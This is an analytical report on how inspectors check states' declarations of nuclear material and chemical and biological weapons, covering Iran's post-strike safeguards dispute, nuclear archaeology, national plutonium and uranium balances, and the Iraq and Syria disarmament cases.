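Iran's main argument is security. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a letter of 3 November, it cited the American president's public threats to attack Iran's nuclear sites again. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that a deputy foreign minister set two conditions for access to the damaged sites: a permanent end to the war and the fulfilment of Iran's demands.

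Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that attacks followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. When the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran objected that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect.

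The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but holds that Iran may not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. It has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and even to examine the Isfahan plant's design documents in Tehran instead of at the site.

Iran reasonably objects to sending inspectors into tunnels that may be bombed, but this is a weaker reason for withholding a written declaration, which would not put any inspector in danger. A leaked declaration could show an attacker where the uranium is, though, and an inspectorate may not be able to keep its promise of confidentiality. The agreement is based on the assumption that a custodian gains more from having an inspector confirm its holdings than it risks by revealing them, and two rounds of bombing have undermined that assumption.

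### What is known about the stock

| Question | Known | Estimated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | How much survived, and in what form |
| Its location | Iran had stored some in the Isfahan tunnels | About 200 kg or more is still there | Where the rest is, and whether Iran has moved any |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025; no inspector has seen it | It is in the tunnel complex | Its exact location and condition, and whether it holds uranium |
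| Diversion | The IAEA cannot rule it out | No published IAEA estimate | Whether any has taken place |

The 440.9 kg is a starting figure from 17 months ago, though newspapers often report it as what Iran has now. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what to add or subtract. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing its damaged plants. This makes further large-scale enrichment there less likely, but does not rule out enrichment at the uninspected plant or with centrifuges elsewhere. The IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges in February 2021, so it does not know how many Iran has.

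If inspectors return, they will need Iran's declaration before they can choose a sample of items to check. They can then look for the containers, compare the numbers and seals on them with the records from before the war, and weigh and measure what is inside. If there are only a few large items, they would have to test nearly all of them.

Intact containers would be easy to check. If the bombing broke some of them open, the uranium is now contamination or rubble, and inspectors would have to measure it as bulk material, with large errors. Iran might report part of it as an accidental loss. That report could be honest, but without the debris to measure, inspectors could not tell it from a false one hiding the removal of 42 kg.

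## Testing a nuclear declaration against past production

Inspectors had verified nearly all of Iran's 440.9 kg before they lost track of it, but they have no such starting figure when a state declares its stock for the first time. The opening stock in an ordinary material balance is the previous period's closing stock, which somebody counted or measured, while in a first declaration it is the figure the state gives. Anything the state leaves out, like custodian C's five extra canisters, is never recorded.

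To find an omission like that, a verifier has to work out how much material the state made, what has happened to it since, and how much should be left.

### From past output to present stock

Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, write the calculation as

material available for weapons = production − tests − losses − other uses.

Most losses are waste. Other uses include fueling naval reactors and diluting material for use in power reactors. A plutonium account also needs entries for radioactive decay and for transfers to and from other countries.

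Suppose a military reactor ran at an average of 200 megawatts of heat for 3,000 days, or 600,000 megawatt-days. Reactors of this kind make roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so it made about 540 kg. Fuel records provide a second estimate. If 900 tonnes of uranium left the reactor and the reprocessing plant reported 0.6 kg of plutonium per tonne, the total is again 540 kg. If shipping records instead show 1,000 tonnes, the total is 600 kg, and the 60 kg difference has to be explained. The second estimate is an independent check only if the plant measured the plutonium rather than calculating it from the reactor's power records, which the first estimate already uses.

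The next step is to subtract removals and losses from the estimated production of 540 kg. Suppose 11 kg went into waste, five test explosions used 30 kg, 5 kg went abroad and 2 kg decayed. That leaves 492 kg. If the state declares 480 kg, 12 kg is unexplained, which is one and a half significant quantities. But if the power records are accurate only to within 5%, the production estimate is uncertain by 27 kg, which could account for the whole gap.

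The errors combine as squares, as they do in a plant's balance, so the largest one accounts for most of the total. Wood and colleagues conclude that it is inefficient to track the disposal of plutonium to the gram while production is uncertain by tonnes. The error in past production also stays the same as the stock shrinks. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate by the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov that Russia has 128 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, give or take 8 tonnes. If Russia disposed of 118 tonnes under perfect supervision, the estimate of what remained would be 10 tonnes, still give or take 8.

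### Reading a reactor's graphite

Records can be lost or forged, so in the early 1990s the physicist Steve Fetter proposed "nuclear archaeology", the use of physical traces in old plants to estimate what they produced. The best-developed method works on reactors with a graphite core. Operators replace the fuel many times, but most of the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life, and neutrons from the fuel slowly change the impurities in it.

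*A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh 2004) explains how to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from impurities in its graphite. Even very pure graphite contains a few parts per million of elements such as titanium and boron. When an atom of titanium-48 absorbs a neutron, it becomes titanium-49, so the ratio of titanium-48 to titanium-49 falls as the reactor runs. The initial amount of titanium doesn't need to be known, because the natural ratio is the same everywhere. A computer model of the reactor uses the measured ratio to calculate how many neutrons passed through the sampled spot, and from that how much plutonium was made in the fuel beside it.

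In a British research reactor called BEPO, for example, boron and uranium ratios indicated about 0.16 grams of plutonium for each centimetre of fuel. A six-metre channel with that output along its whole length would have produced 96 grams. Output varies across a core, so analysts sample many points, fit a smooth three-dimensional map to the results and add up the output. A state would find it very hard to fake the evidence, since only neutrons can change the ratios in this way.

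The main test took place in the 1990s at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2002), in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*, describe how a team from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States took 90 samples from one of the station's two reactors. The operator supplied the design and operating history but withheld its plutonium figure until the team had made its estimate. The team estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, mainly from titanium in the samples, with a standard error of 5.2%, or about 190 kg. The operator's figure differed from this by less than 0.3%, or about 11 kg.

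A verifier should rely on the 5.2% standard error rather than the more impressive 0.3% difference from the operator's figure. If the standard error was right, an estimate would fall within 0.3% of the true figure only about one time in 22. The team was therefore either lucky or overestimated its error, and a single test can't show which. The operator's figure also came from reprocessing records, which have their own errors.

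Sampling is slow but practical. In 2022 an American and British team returned to Trawsfynydd to sample the other reactor, more than 30 years after it had shut down. *Trepanning Graphite Samples at a Shutdown Magnox Reactor* (Bowerman, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team lowered a cutting tool 12 to 20 metres into the core and had to know the tool's position to within 6 mm. The team collected 48 samples in 14 working days, half of them for estimating the reactor's total output.

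### What a few per cent means in Russia

Russia made its weapons plutonium in 13 reactors, nearly all of them with graphite cores. In 2014, Wood and colleagues calculated how precise the graphite method could be for these reactors. They used Diakov's estimate of 145,175 kg for total production and assumed an error of 2.55% for each reactor, plus 2% for plutonium lost in reprocessing. The standard error for all 13 reactors together was 1,454 kg, or about 180 significant quantities.

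That is a great improvement on 8 tonnes, but it assumes that the reactors' errors are independent and partly cancel out. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the errors would add up to 4,704 kg. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because Russia reprocessed fuel from many reactors at a few plants, and a wrong figure for one plant's losses would affect the estimates for all the reactors whose fuel it reprocessed. At 30 samples per reactor and the Trawsfynydd rate of three or four a day, one team would need about 110 days of sampling, not counting time to move equipment between reactors.

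The method's uncertainty also depends on how much is known about a reactor's past. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, modelled a fuel channel of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The uncertainty was 3.4% when they knew fairly well how long the fuel had stayed in the reactor, and 8.4% when they allowed a much wider range. For a reactor that had made 50 kg of plutonium, that would be 1.7 kg and 4.2 kg, both less than one significant quantity. Nuclear archaeology may therefore be able to establish how much plutonium a small programme produced, but for a very large programme it can only reduce the uncertainty.

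Even after a reactor is demolished, waste from reprocessing its fuel may contain evidence of how it was operated. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) used computer models to infer the type of reactor, the time since the fuel was in it and how heavily the fuel had been used from isotope ratios in the waste.

Some evidence can be gathered without access to nuclear sites. Reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spreads through the atmosphere. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009*, by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes how Western analysts could estimate Soviet plutonium production during the Cold War. They measured the world total of krypton-85, subtracted what Western plants had released, and based the estimate on the rest.

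### Uranium leaves fainter traces

Enrichment plants have no equivalent of the graphite, but they leave behind tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment. Fetter suggested using the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in the tails to work out how highly a plant had enriched its product. Combined with the total weight of the tails, this would also show how much product it had made. The method would require many samples, because the tails come from decades of changing operations.

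Even perfect tails measurements would do little to narrow the uncertainty about how much highly enriched uranium Russia produced. According to Wood and colleagues, the best estimate is 1,250 tonnes, plus or minus 120 tonnes. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the plants' total enrichment work, and exact uranium-235 measurements of the tails would remove only 7 to 10 tonnes of it. As of 2014, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was also studying thin layers of corrosion inside centrifuges, which may record the enrichment of the gas that passed through. It had shown that the method worked in principle, but the layers may stop accumulating uranium after a while.

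### North Korea: 90 grams

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and took samples of plutonium and waste. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The results pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from.

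The laboratory work showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. The waste could have helped inspectors estimate the error, and American satellite images showed two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden some. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel too quickly for inspectors to record where each rod had been. Those positions would have helped show whether the fuel was the original load or a replacement for one North Korea had already reprocessed.

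The missing plutonium could amount to grams or several kilograms, and nobody outside North Korea has established which. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) uses the case to illustrate a weakness of conventional methods, which can measure past production only at certain times, well after it has happened. If a state shuts inspectors out before then, they learn nothing about the quantity. The study examines detectors that pick up antineutrinos, particles that a running reactor emits constantly. With these detectors, inspectors could estimate the plutonium in a core to within about 15% without knowing the core's history, and they would keep everything recorded up to the day they had to leave.

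Inspectors could still sample the graphite if they returned to Yongbyon. But the reactor has operated again since 1994, and the graphite reflects its lifetime output. To work out how much plutonium it made before 1992, inspectors would have to subtract everything it made later, and they would again need North Korea's records to do that.

### South Africa: an account that nearly closed

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium that year. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Outside researchers estimate that South Africa produced about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium in total, of which about 480 kg was in the weapons programme.

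The IAEA had to check whether South Africa had declared all the enriched uranium it had produced. The inspectors had the enrichment plant's operating records and could question the people who had run it. They compared the amount of uranium-235 that had gone into the plant with the amount that had come out in the product and the tails, and the two did not quite match. In September 1993 the agency nevertheless concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, given the uncertainties in such old data.

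The tails were the main difficulty, because a tiny error in their enrichment makes a large difference to the balance. If a plant has 400 tonnes of tails and records them as 0.45% uranium-235 when they are 0.44%, it overstates the uranium-235 in them by 40 kg, which could hide enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

The evidence for South Africa's account was the plant's own logbooks, checked against its tails and its former staff, and no outside record settled the matter. The evidence was convincing largely because these three sources agreed and South Africa kept answering questions. An imbalance remains. The IAEA judged it too small to contradict the declaration, but that does not prove that every kilogram was there. North Korea declared a much smaller quantity, but its declaration ended up in much greater doubt because it closed off the evidence that could have explained the mismatch.

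### The United States: 2.4 tonnes

The US Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) is an unusually complete public account of a nuclear-armed state's plutonium stock. It combines paper records from the 1940s onwards with data from the national database.

| Entry | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Production | 103.4 |
| Received from research reactors, industry and abroad | 8.3 |
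| Used in war and tests | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −7.8 |
| Lost to decay, fission and transmutation | −1.8 |
| Sent abroad or to industry | −1.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Book inventory | 97.8 |
| Actual inventory in September 2009 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.4 |

The department calls the gap an inventory difference, another term for material unaccounted for. The gap equals 300 significant quantities. It was 2.8 tonnes in 1994, before workers closing down old plants recovered 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats in Colorado, which had made plutonium parts for bombs, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford in Washington state.

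A comparison between sender and receiver explains much of the rest. From 1954 to 1970 Rocky Flats recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho for burial. In 1995 a joint study by the two sites raised this to 1,101.2 kg, because drums of waste could not be measured properly in the 1950s and 1960s. The study lowered the figures for 1967 and 1968, which is mildly reassuring because people who only wanted to close the gap would have had little reason to do that. The extra 769 kg would reduce the difference at Rocky Flats from 0.9 to about 0.1 tonnes and the national total to about 1.6 tonnes, although the department had not yet made that adjustment in its balance. Hanford accounts for 1.1 tonnes of what would remain. The department thinks waste is the likely cause there too, but has not traced it in the same way.

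Waste could more than account for the gap in the plutonium balance. Before this update, *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that American weapons plants had discarded about 12.7 tonnes of plutonium by 2009. If that figure replaced the 7.8 tonnes in the balance, the country would have 2.5 tonnes more plutonium than its books could account for. Either the production estimate would then have to be too low or the waste estimate too high. The department's waste managers put the total at 9.7 tonnes and warn of a wide margin of uncertainty. With their figure, the gap would shrink to 0.5 tonnes.

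The American uranium history is less settled. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports a difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, out of a stock of about 741 tonnes. Officials blamed missing documents, poor early instruments and records not designed for this purpose. In some cases they had used average figures or inferred from their knowledge of the process that material was highly enriched. In 1994 the department had announced a wrong figure for total production, 994 tonnes. The Panel cites this error as a warning against compiling a history from management reports and memories instead of balances that add up. Wood and colleagues point out that the official history gives production to five significant figures without any explicit indication of their accuracy.

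### Britain: missing records

Britain reviewed its highly enriched uranium in 2006 and found 21.64 tonnes, 0.22 tonnes less than its records of production and use implied. According to Wood and colleagues, the government attributed the difference to missing or hard-to-interpret records and inaccurate measurements in the early years. If the missing uranium were weapons-grade, it would amount to about eight significant quantities.

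A similar review of plutonium found a difference of 0.29 tonnes, with much the same explanation. In this case the government reported that the stock was larger than the surviving records could account for. The surplus rules out a net loss on paper, but it also means that the records omitted at least 290 kg of plutonium. A theft of 20 kg would have gone unnoticed, because it would only have reduced the surplus to 270 kg.

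The government's own audits revealed both British differences. No foreign inspector has resolved either, and unlike the Americans at Rocky Flats, the auditors did not trace the gap to particular shipments.

### Bookkeeping or loss?

Officials in both countries attribute these gaps to poor records and old instruments, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The American plutonium gap shrank when workers cleaned out the buildings, as it would if plutonium had been stuck in the equipment. A receiving site could account for hundreds of kilograms in waste that the sender had undercounted. The gaps are also within a few per cent of production, about what one would expect from the measurements of the time.

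None of this rules out a loss. The department's contractors investigated each difference and the department reviewed their findings, so the organisation responsible for the plutonium also decided what had probably happened to it. Waste is a convenient explanation because almost nobody will dig it up and measure it again. If auditors raise the waste estimate until the account balances, they repeat the mistake of calculating waste by subtraction, on a national scale. 8 kg is only a third of one per cent of the 2.4-tonne gap, and explaining 95% of the gap would still leave 120 kg unaccounted for.

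Plutonium left in waste and equipment, along with calculation errors, very probably explains most of the gap, since a thief would have had to remove tonnes of plutonium to create it. But the historical balance cannot show whether someone stole a few kilograms decades ago.

The remaining doubt matters more when there are fewer weapons. The Panel calculates that the two original American differences, 2.8 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, would be enough for more than 1,000 weapons. The IAEA's significant quantities give a figure of about 480, so the Panel evidently assumes designs that need less material. Either number is small compared with a Cold War arsenal, but would be alarming if each country had agreed to keep 100 weapons or none.

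### Starting before the history is complete

American and British experience suggests that a state would need several years to compile a complete history, and outside checks would take longer. Canada, which never built a bomb and separated only about 17 kg of plutonium for itself, submitted more than 300,000 pages of records.

The Panel proposes that states first declare their total stocks, then break them down by type of material, by site and finally by individual container. Britain's 1998 declaration gave little more than the totals. Inspectors cannot verify a total directly, but other governments can compare it with their own estimates, and a published figure is awkward to change without an explanation.

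Another proposal, deferred verification, deals with material that a state will not show anyone because it is inside weapons. Suppose a state declares 100 tonnes of plutonium, opens 60 to inspectors and keeps 40 in a closed group of sites. Inspectors verify the 60 tonnes and measure whatever leaves the closed sites as the state dismantles its weapons and converts the plutonium into forms that are no longer secret. If 39.5 tonnes have come out by the time the sites are empty, inspectors can go in and look for the other half tonne in the equipment and waste.

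Deferred verification would let inspections start at once, without access to warheads. But the declared 100 tonnes would remain untested for as long as the weapons exist, perhaps for decades. If the state had made 105 tonnes and hidden five elsewhere, every measurement at the closed sites could still agree with its declaration. Only the production history could point to the extra five tonnes, so inspectors would still need that history eventually.

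The evidence for that history may not last as long as the weapons. Staff who can interpret the records retire and die, and operators demolish reactors and bury waste. A state could store samples of graphite and waste now and preserve its records, perhaps with a cryptographic commitment so that nobody could alter them before their release. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* urges states to carry out nuclear archaeology before they decommission old plants and permanently dispose of the waste. Wood and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the graphite method on Hanford's KE reactor. In their 2014 paper, they estimated that they had about 12 months before its core was due to be encased, after which sampling would cost much more.

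## Chemical and biological weapon declarations that did not reconcile

Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor made from its graphite, but chemical and biological weapons plants leave no evidence as useful. To check a doubtful declaration of these weapons, inspectors depend on documents, interviews and whatever remains of the weapons. Iraq's documents did not account for all of its weapons, and several governments concluded that the missing ones still existed. In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stockpile, but the declaration was incomplete.

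### Iraq's balance

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and to let inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) supervise their destruction. In its closing account, UNSCOM (1999) describes a material balance that compares what Iraq had made or imported with what it had used up or destroyed. Iraq had to supply the evidence for both amounts.

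The method worked best for the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported.

| What happened to the missiles | Number declared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some tests |
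| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors verified the destruction |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 missiles |

The missile supplier gave UNSCOM its own delivery figures and engine serial numbers, so the starting total did not depend on Iraq's word. Engines also survive an explosion well enough for inspectors to dig them up and identify them years later. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members accepted that 817 of the 819 missiles were accounted for.

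Few other weapons left such good evidence. UNSCOM did not attempt a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side of it. It also warned that many of its other balances started from totals that Iraq had declared but nobody had verified.

### Destruction without a record

Iraq admitted that it had kept back some of its weapons after the Security Council's order in April 1991. According to Iraqi officials, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, then ordered them destroyed in early July. No inspectors were present, and Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the documents. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) reports that UNSCOM, the commission UNMOVIC replaced, had struggled to establish when Iraq destroyed the material that summer and how much it destroyed, especially of chemical and biological agents, precursor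 chemicals and missile fuel.

Suppose a state made 1,000 tonnes of a chemical, used 600, gave inspectors 250 to destroy, and says it poured the remaining 150 into the ground. If the inspectors record 150 tonnes as dumped, the account balances whatever the state did with the chemical, because the figure comes from subtraction, like the plutonium plant's figure for waste. If they record none as dumped, 150 tonnes are unaccounted for, although the state may have none left. Soil samples can show that somebody dumped the chemical there, but they don't reliably show how much.

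Iraq declared that it had 127,941 filled and unfilled chemical munitions in January 1991, according to a summary by a Parliament of Australia committee. UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 unfilled munitions and 550 usable shells filled with mustard agent, together about 13% of the total.

### The bombs Iraq said it had dropped

The starting figure for 1991 also depended on how many munitions Iraq had used against Iran in the 1980s. In July 1998 an inspection team at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document recording this use. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and kept it, but UNSCOM had learned enough to report that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared using.

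Iraq later gave the document to UNMOVIC. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 bombs between 1983 and 1988, while the document listed 13,000. He estimated that the 6,500 bombs making up the difference would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

Nobody had seen the 6,500 bombs or the 1,000 tonnes. The first figure was the difference between Iraq's declaration and an Iraqi air force document, and the second was an estimate of what those bombs would have contained. Iraq might have kept the bombs and overstated its use to hide them, the air force document might have been incomplete, or officials compiling the declaration years later might have overestimated how many were used.

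The Washington Institute, an American think tank, used the document in an analysis of what Iraq might still be hiding. Blix was more careful, saying of the 1,000 tonnes in February 2003 that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out.

### Counting tails instead of bombs

A different gap involved the R-400, a bomb that Iraq developed for chemical agents and also filled with biological ones. Iraq had made 1,550 and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 on its own, including 157 filled with biological agents. UNSCOM could not account for about 500 of the bombs because the remains were in such poor condition.

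The inspectors therefore asked what had happened to the bombs' parachute tail sections. If Iraq had obtained 1,600 tails and 50 were still unused, for example, it could have completed no more than 1,550 bombs. Such a count would set an upper limit on production without anyone having to piece together wreckage, but it could not show which bombs had held biological agents. Iraq supplied the information, but UNSCOM had not yet checked it in the field when its inspections ended in December 1998.

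UN inspectors did not return until 27 November 2002. In February 2003, an UNMOVIC team repeatedly visited excavations at the range where Iraq said it had destroyed the biological bombs (UN News, *UN inspectors resume destroying Iraqi mustard shells, visit biological arms site*, 2003). In early March, Iraq was preparing a proposal for verifying how much anthrax and VX, a nerve agent, it had destroyed (UN News, *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles*, 2003). The inspectors left on 18 March, just before the American-led invasion.

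The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* quotes UNMOVIC's May report that its long list of unresolved issues "was not shortened" by the inspections or by Iraq's documents. This finding was less serious than it sounds, because the list recorded missing evidence about the past. Inspectors could find every building they searched empty and still have no record of what happened in the summer of 1991.

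### What turned up after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with British and Australian members, searched Iraq after the invasion, questioned officials and went through captured documents. In 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no store of 6,500 bombs and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons after 1991.

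The group did find old chemical munitions, 53 by the time of its main report. By 2006 coalition forces had recovered about 500, and in 2014 The New York Times reported that American and American-trained Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 between 2004 and 2011. All came from the programme that ended in 1991. Many were corroded, but some injured the soldiers who handled them.

These finds show that Iraq still had chemical weapons, but they were not the active arsenal that governments had warned about. Iraq's claim to have "lost" 550 shells seems less absurd given that thousands of munitions were scattered around the country. Some of the finds may have been munitions UNSCOM could not account for, but without complete records, nobody could match them individually.

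The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons and bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, but could not document that the destruction was complete. It thought an official transfer of weapons to Syria was unlikely, but could not rule out that someone had moved small amounts of related material there. Looting after the invasion had stripped many sites that might have held evidence.

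### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

Iraq could not show what had happened to these weapons, and governments wrongly concluded that it still had them. They also relied on defectors and other intelligence. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which the CIA published in October 2002, stated as fact that Iraq had begun producing chemical agents again. But much of the claims' apparent precision came from the missing quantities, and a figure such as 1,000 tonnes is easily mistaken for an estimate of a stockpile.

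Those who drew the inference could reply that Iraq bore the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information. It was right to refuse, because if inspectors had to prove possession, a custodian could get itself declared disarmed by destroying its records.

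The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Placing it on Iraq gave good reason not to certify that the country had disarmed, and perhaps to keep sanctions in place, but it was not evidence that any bomb existed. Iraq may also have been unable to meet the burden, since a state that has destroyed both its weapons and the records cannot produce the records later. UNMOVIC tried to specify what Iraq could do to resolve each issue, but acknowledged that it was often hard to list every way of doing so.

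The better defence was that Iraq had lied before, denying until July 1995 that it had a biological weapons programme. By April of that year, UNSCOM had established that Iraq could not account for materials suited to such a programme, including large imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. It concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used them to make biological agents. Iraq admitted the programme on 1 July and, after Hussein Kamal defected in August, also admitted filling weapons with biological agents. It then handed over documents from Kamal's chicken farm, which forced UNSCOM to withdraw earlier favourable conclusions.

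Iraq's other explanations often failed too. It said that nobody needed to account for the 550 mustard shells because their contents would have degraded long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and the agent was still 94 to 97% pure after seven years. Inspectors also accounted for 43 to 45 of the 45 special missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own, but Iraq's account of what had been inside them was apparently false. Iraq said that it had never put VX into weapons, yet laboratories found traces of VX breakdown products on the destroyed warheads.

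Anyone who knew this history was right to distrust Iraq's declarations. It does not follow that each gap was further evidence of hidden weapons, because a state that destroys weapons secretly leaves much the same gaps as one that keeps them. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Iraq kept a stockpile at 40%. He thinks the records would have gaps 95% of the time if it had, and 90% of the time if it had secretly destroyed everything. Finding the gaps should raise his estimate only to

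(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.41.

If inspectors then search the most likely sites and find nothing, and the analyst thinks they had a 50% chance of missing a real stockpile, his estimate should fall to about 26%. The numbers are invented, but they show why four months of searching deserved more weight than a list of missing documents. An analyst who starts at 90% would still end up above 80%, so distrust of Iraq probably raised estimates more than the gaps in its declarations did.

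In 1995, UNSCOM correctly inferred that Iraq had probably run a biological programme. The inference succeeded because the imports were well established and Iraq could not show a legitimate use for them. It was also narrower, since UNSCOM did not need to show that the weapons still existed.

### Syria's declared stockpile

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW, the inspectorate in The Hague, eventually verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

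The figures for the declared stock therefore reconciled almost perfectly, but the OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues that inspectors have raised since 2014, seven of them resolved by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a post on a blog about Arab politics, reports that Syria had amended the declaration 17 times by September 2021.

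Amendments alone do not show bad faith, since an honest state also corrects its mistakes. Much stronger evidence was the finding by OPCW investigators that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah in attacks in March 2017. By then Syria had been a member of the OPCW for more than three years, and its declared stockpile was gone. As Al-Bab points out, the government had either failed to declare some of its sarin or made more. Either way its declarations were false, although the attacks did not show how much sarin it had left.

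In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the attacks and all its remaining weapons, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights.

Russia still maintains that the OPCW kept the issues open for political reasons. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the file could have been closed much earlier if the inspectors had acted in good faith, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The discoveries of the previous few months make that claim hard to believe.

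### What Syria's new authorities have disclosed

After President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024, the new government began to help the OPCW's inspectors. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. They had found two chemical warfare agents in buried, deteriorating barrels and concluded that at least four of the locations might have to be declared.

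In May a team visiting undeclared locations found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

In June, Syria amended the declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities for the newly found items. In August, inspectors confirmed that the inventories matched the new entries and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. ThePrint describes their category as unfilled munitions and related equipment, so destroying them did not reduce any stock of agent.

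The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports. Syria was originally to regain them only after completing everything the Council had demanded in 2020, but in November 2025 the member states let the Council decide on the basis of progress instead. The decision therefore rewarded cooperation and did not certify that Syria's declaration was complete.

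By October, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to its foreign minister. He also warned that land mines, damaged sites and records hidden or destroyed under Assad were slowing the work, Arab News reports in *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. According to the Syrian state news agency SANA, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 24 November that a team had found more equipment earlier that month, probably for making or using chemical weapons.

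### Why the two cases came out differently

Iraq and Syria both gave false declarations, withheld documents and obstructed inspectors, so a verifier could not have told the two cases apart by the governments' behavior. Counting unresolved issues would not have helped either, because UNMOVIC had about 100 for Iraq, which turned out to have no active arsenal, and the OPCW had 26 for Syria, which was still using sarin.

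The dates of the physical evidence were much more useful. The VX traces in Iraq came from warheads that Iraq had already destroyed, and the air force document concerned bombs from the 1980s. Both showed that Iraq had misdescribed its past, but unrecorded destruction in 1991 could explain why nothing was left. Earlier destruction could not explain the sarin at Ltamenah, because it was dropped in 2017, after the destruction in Syria in 2014.

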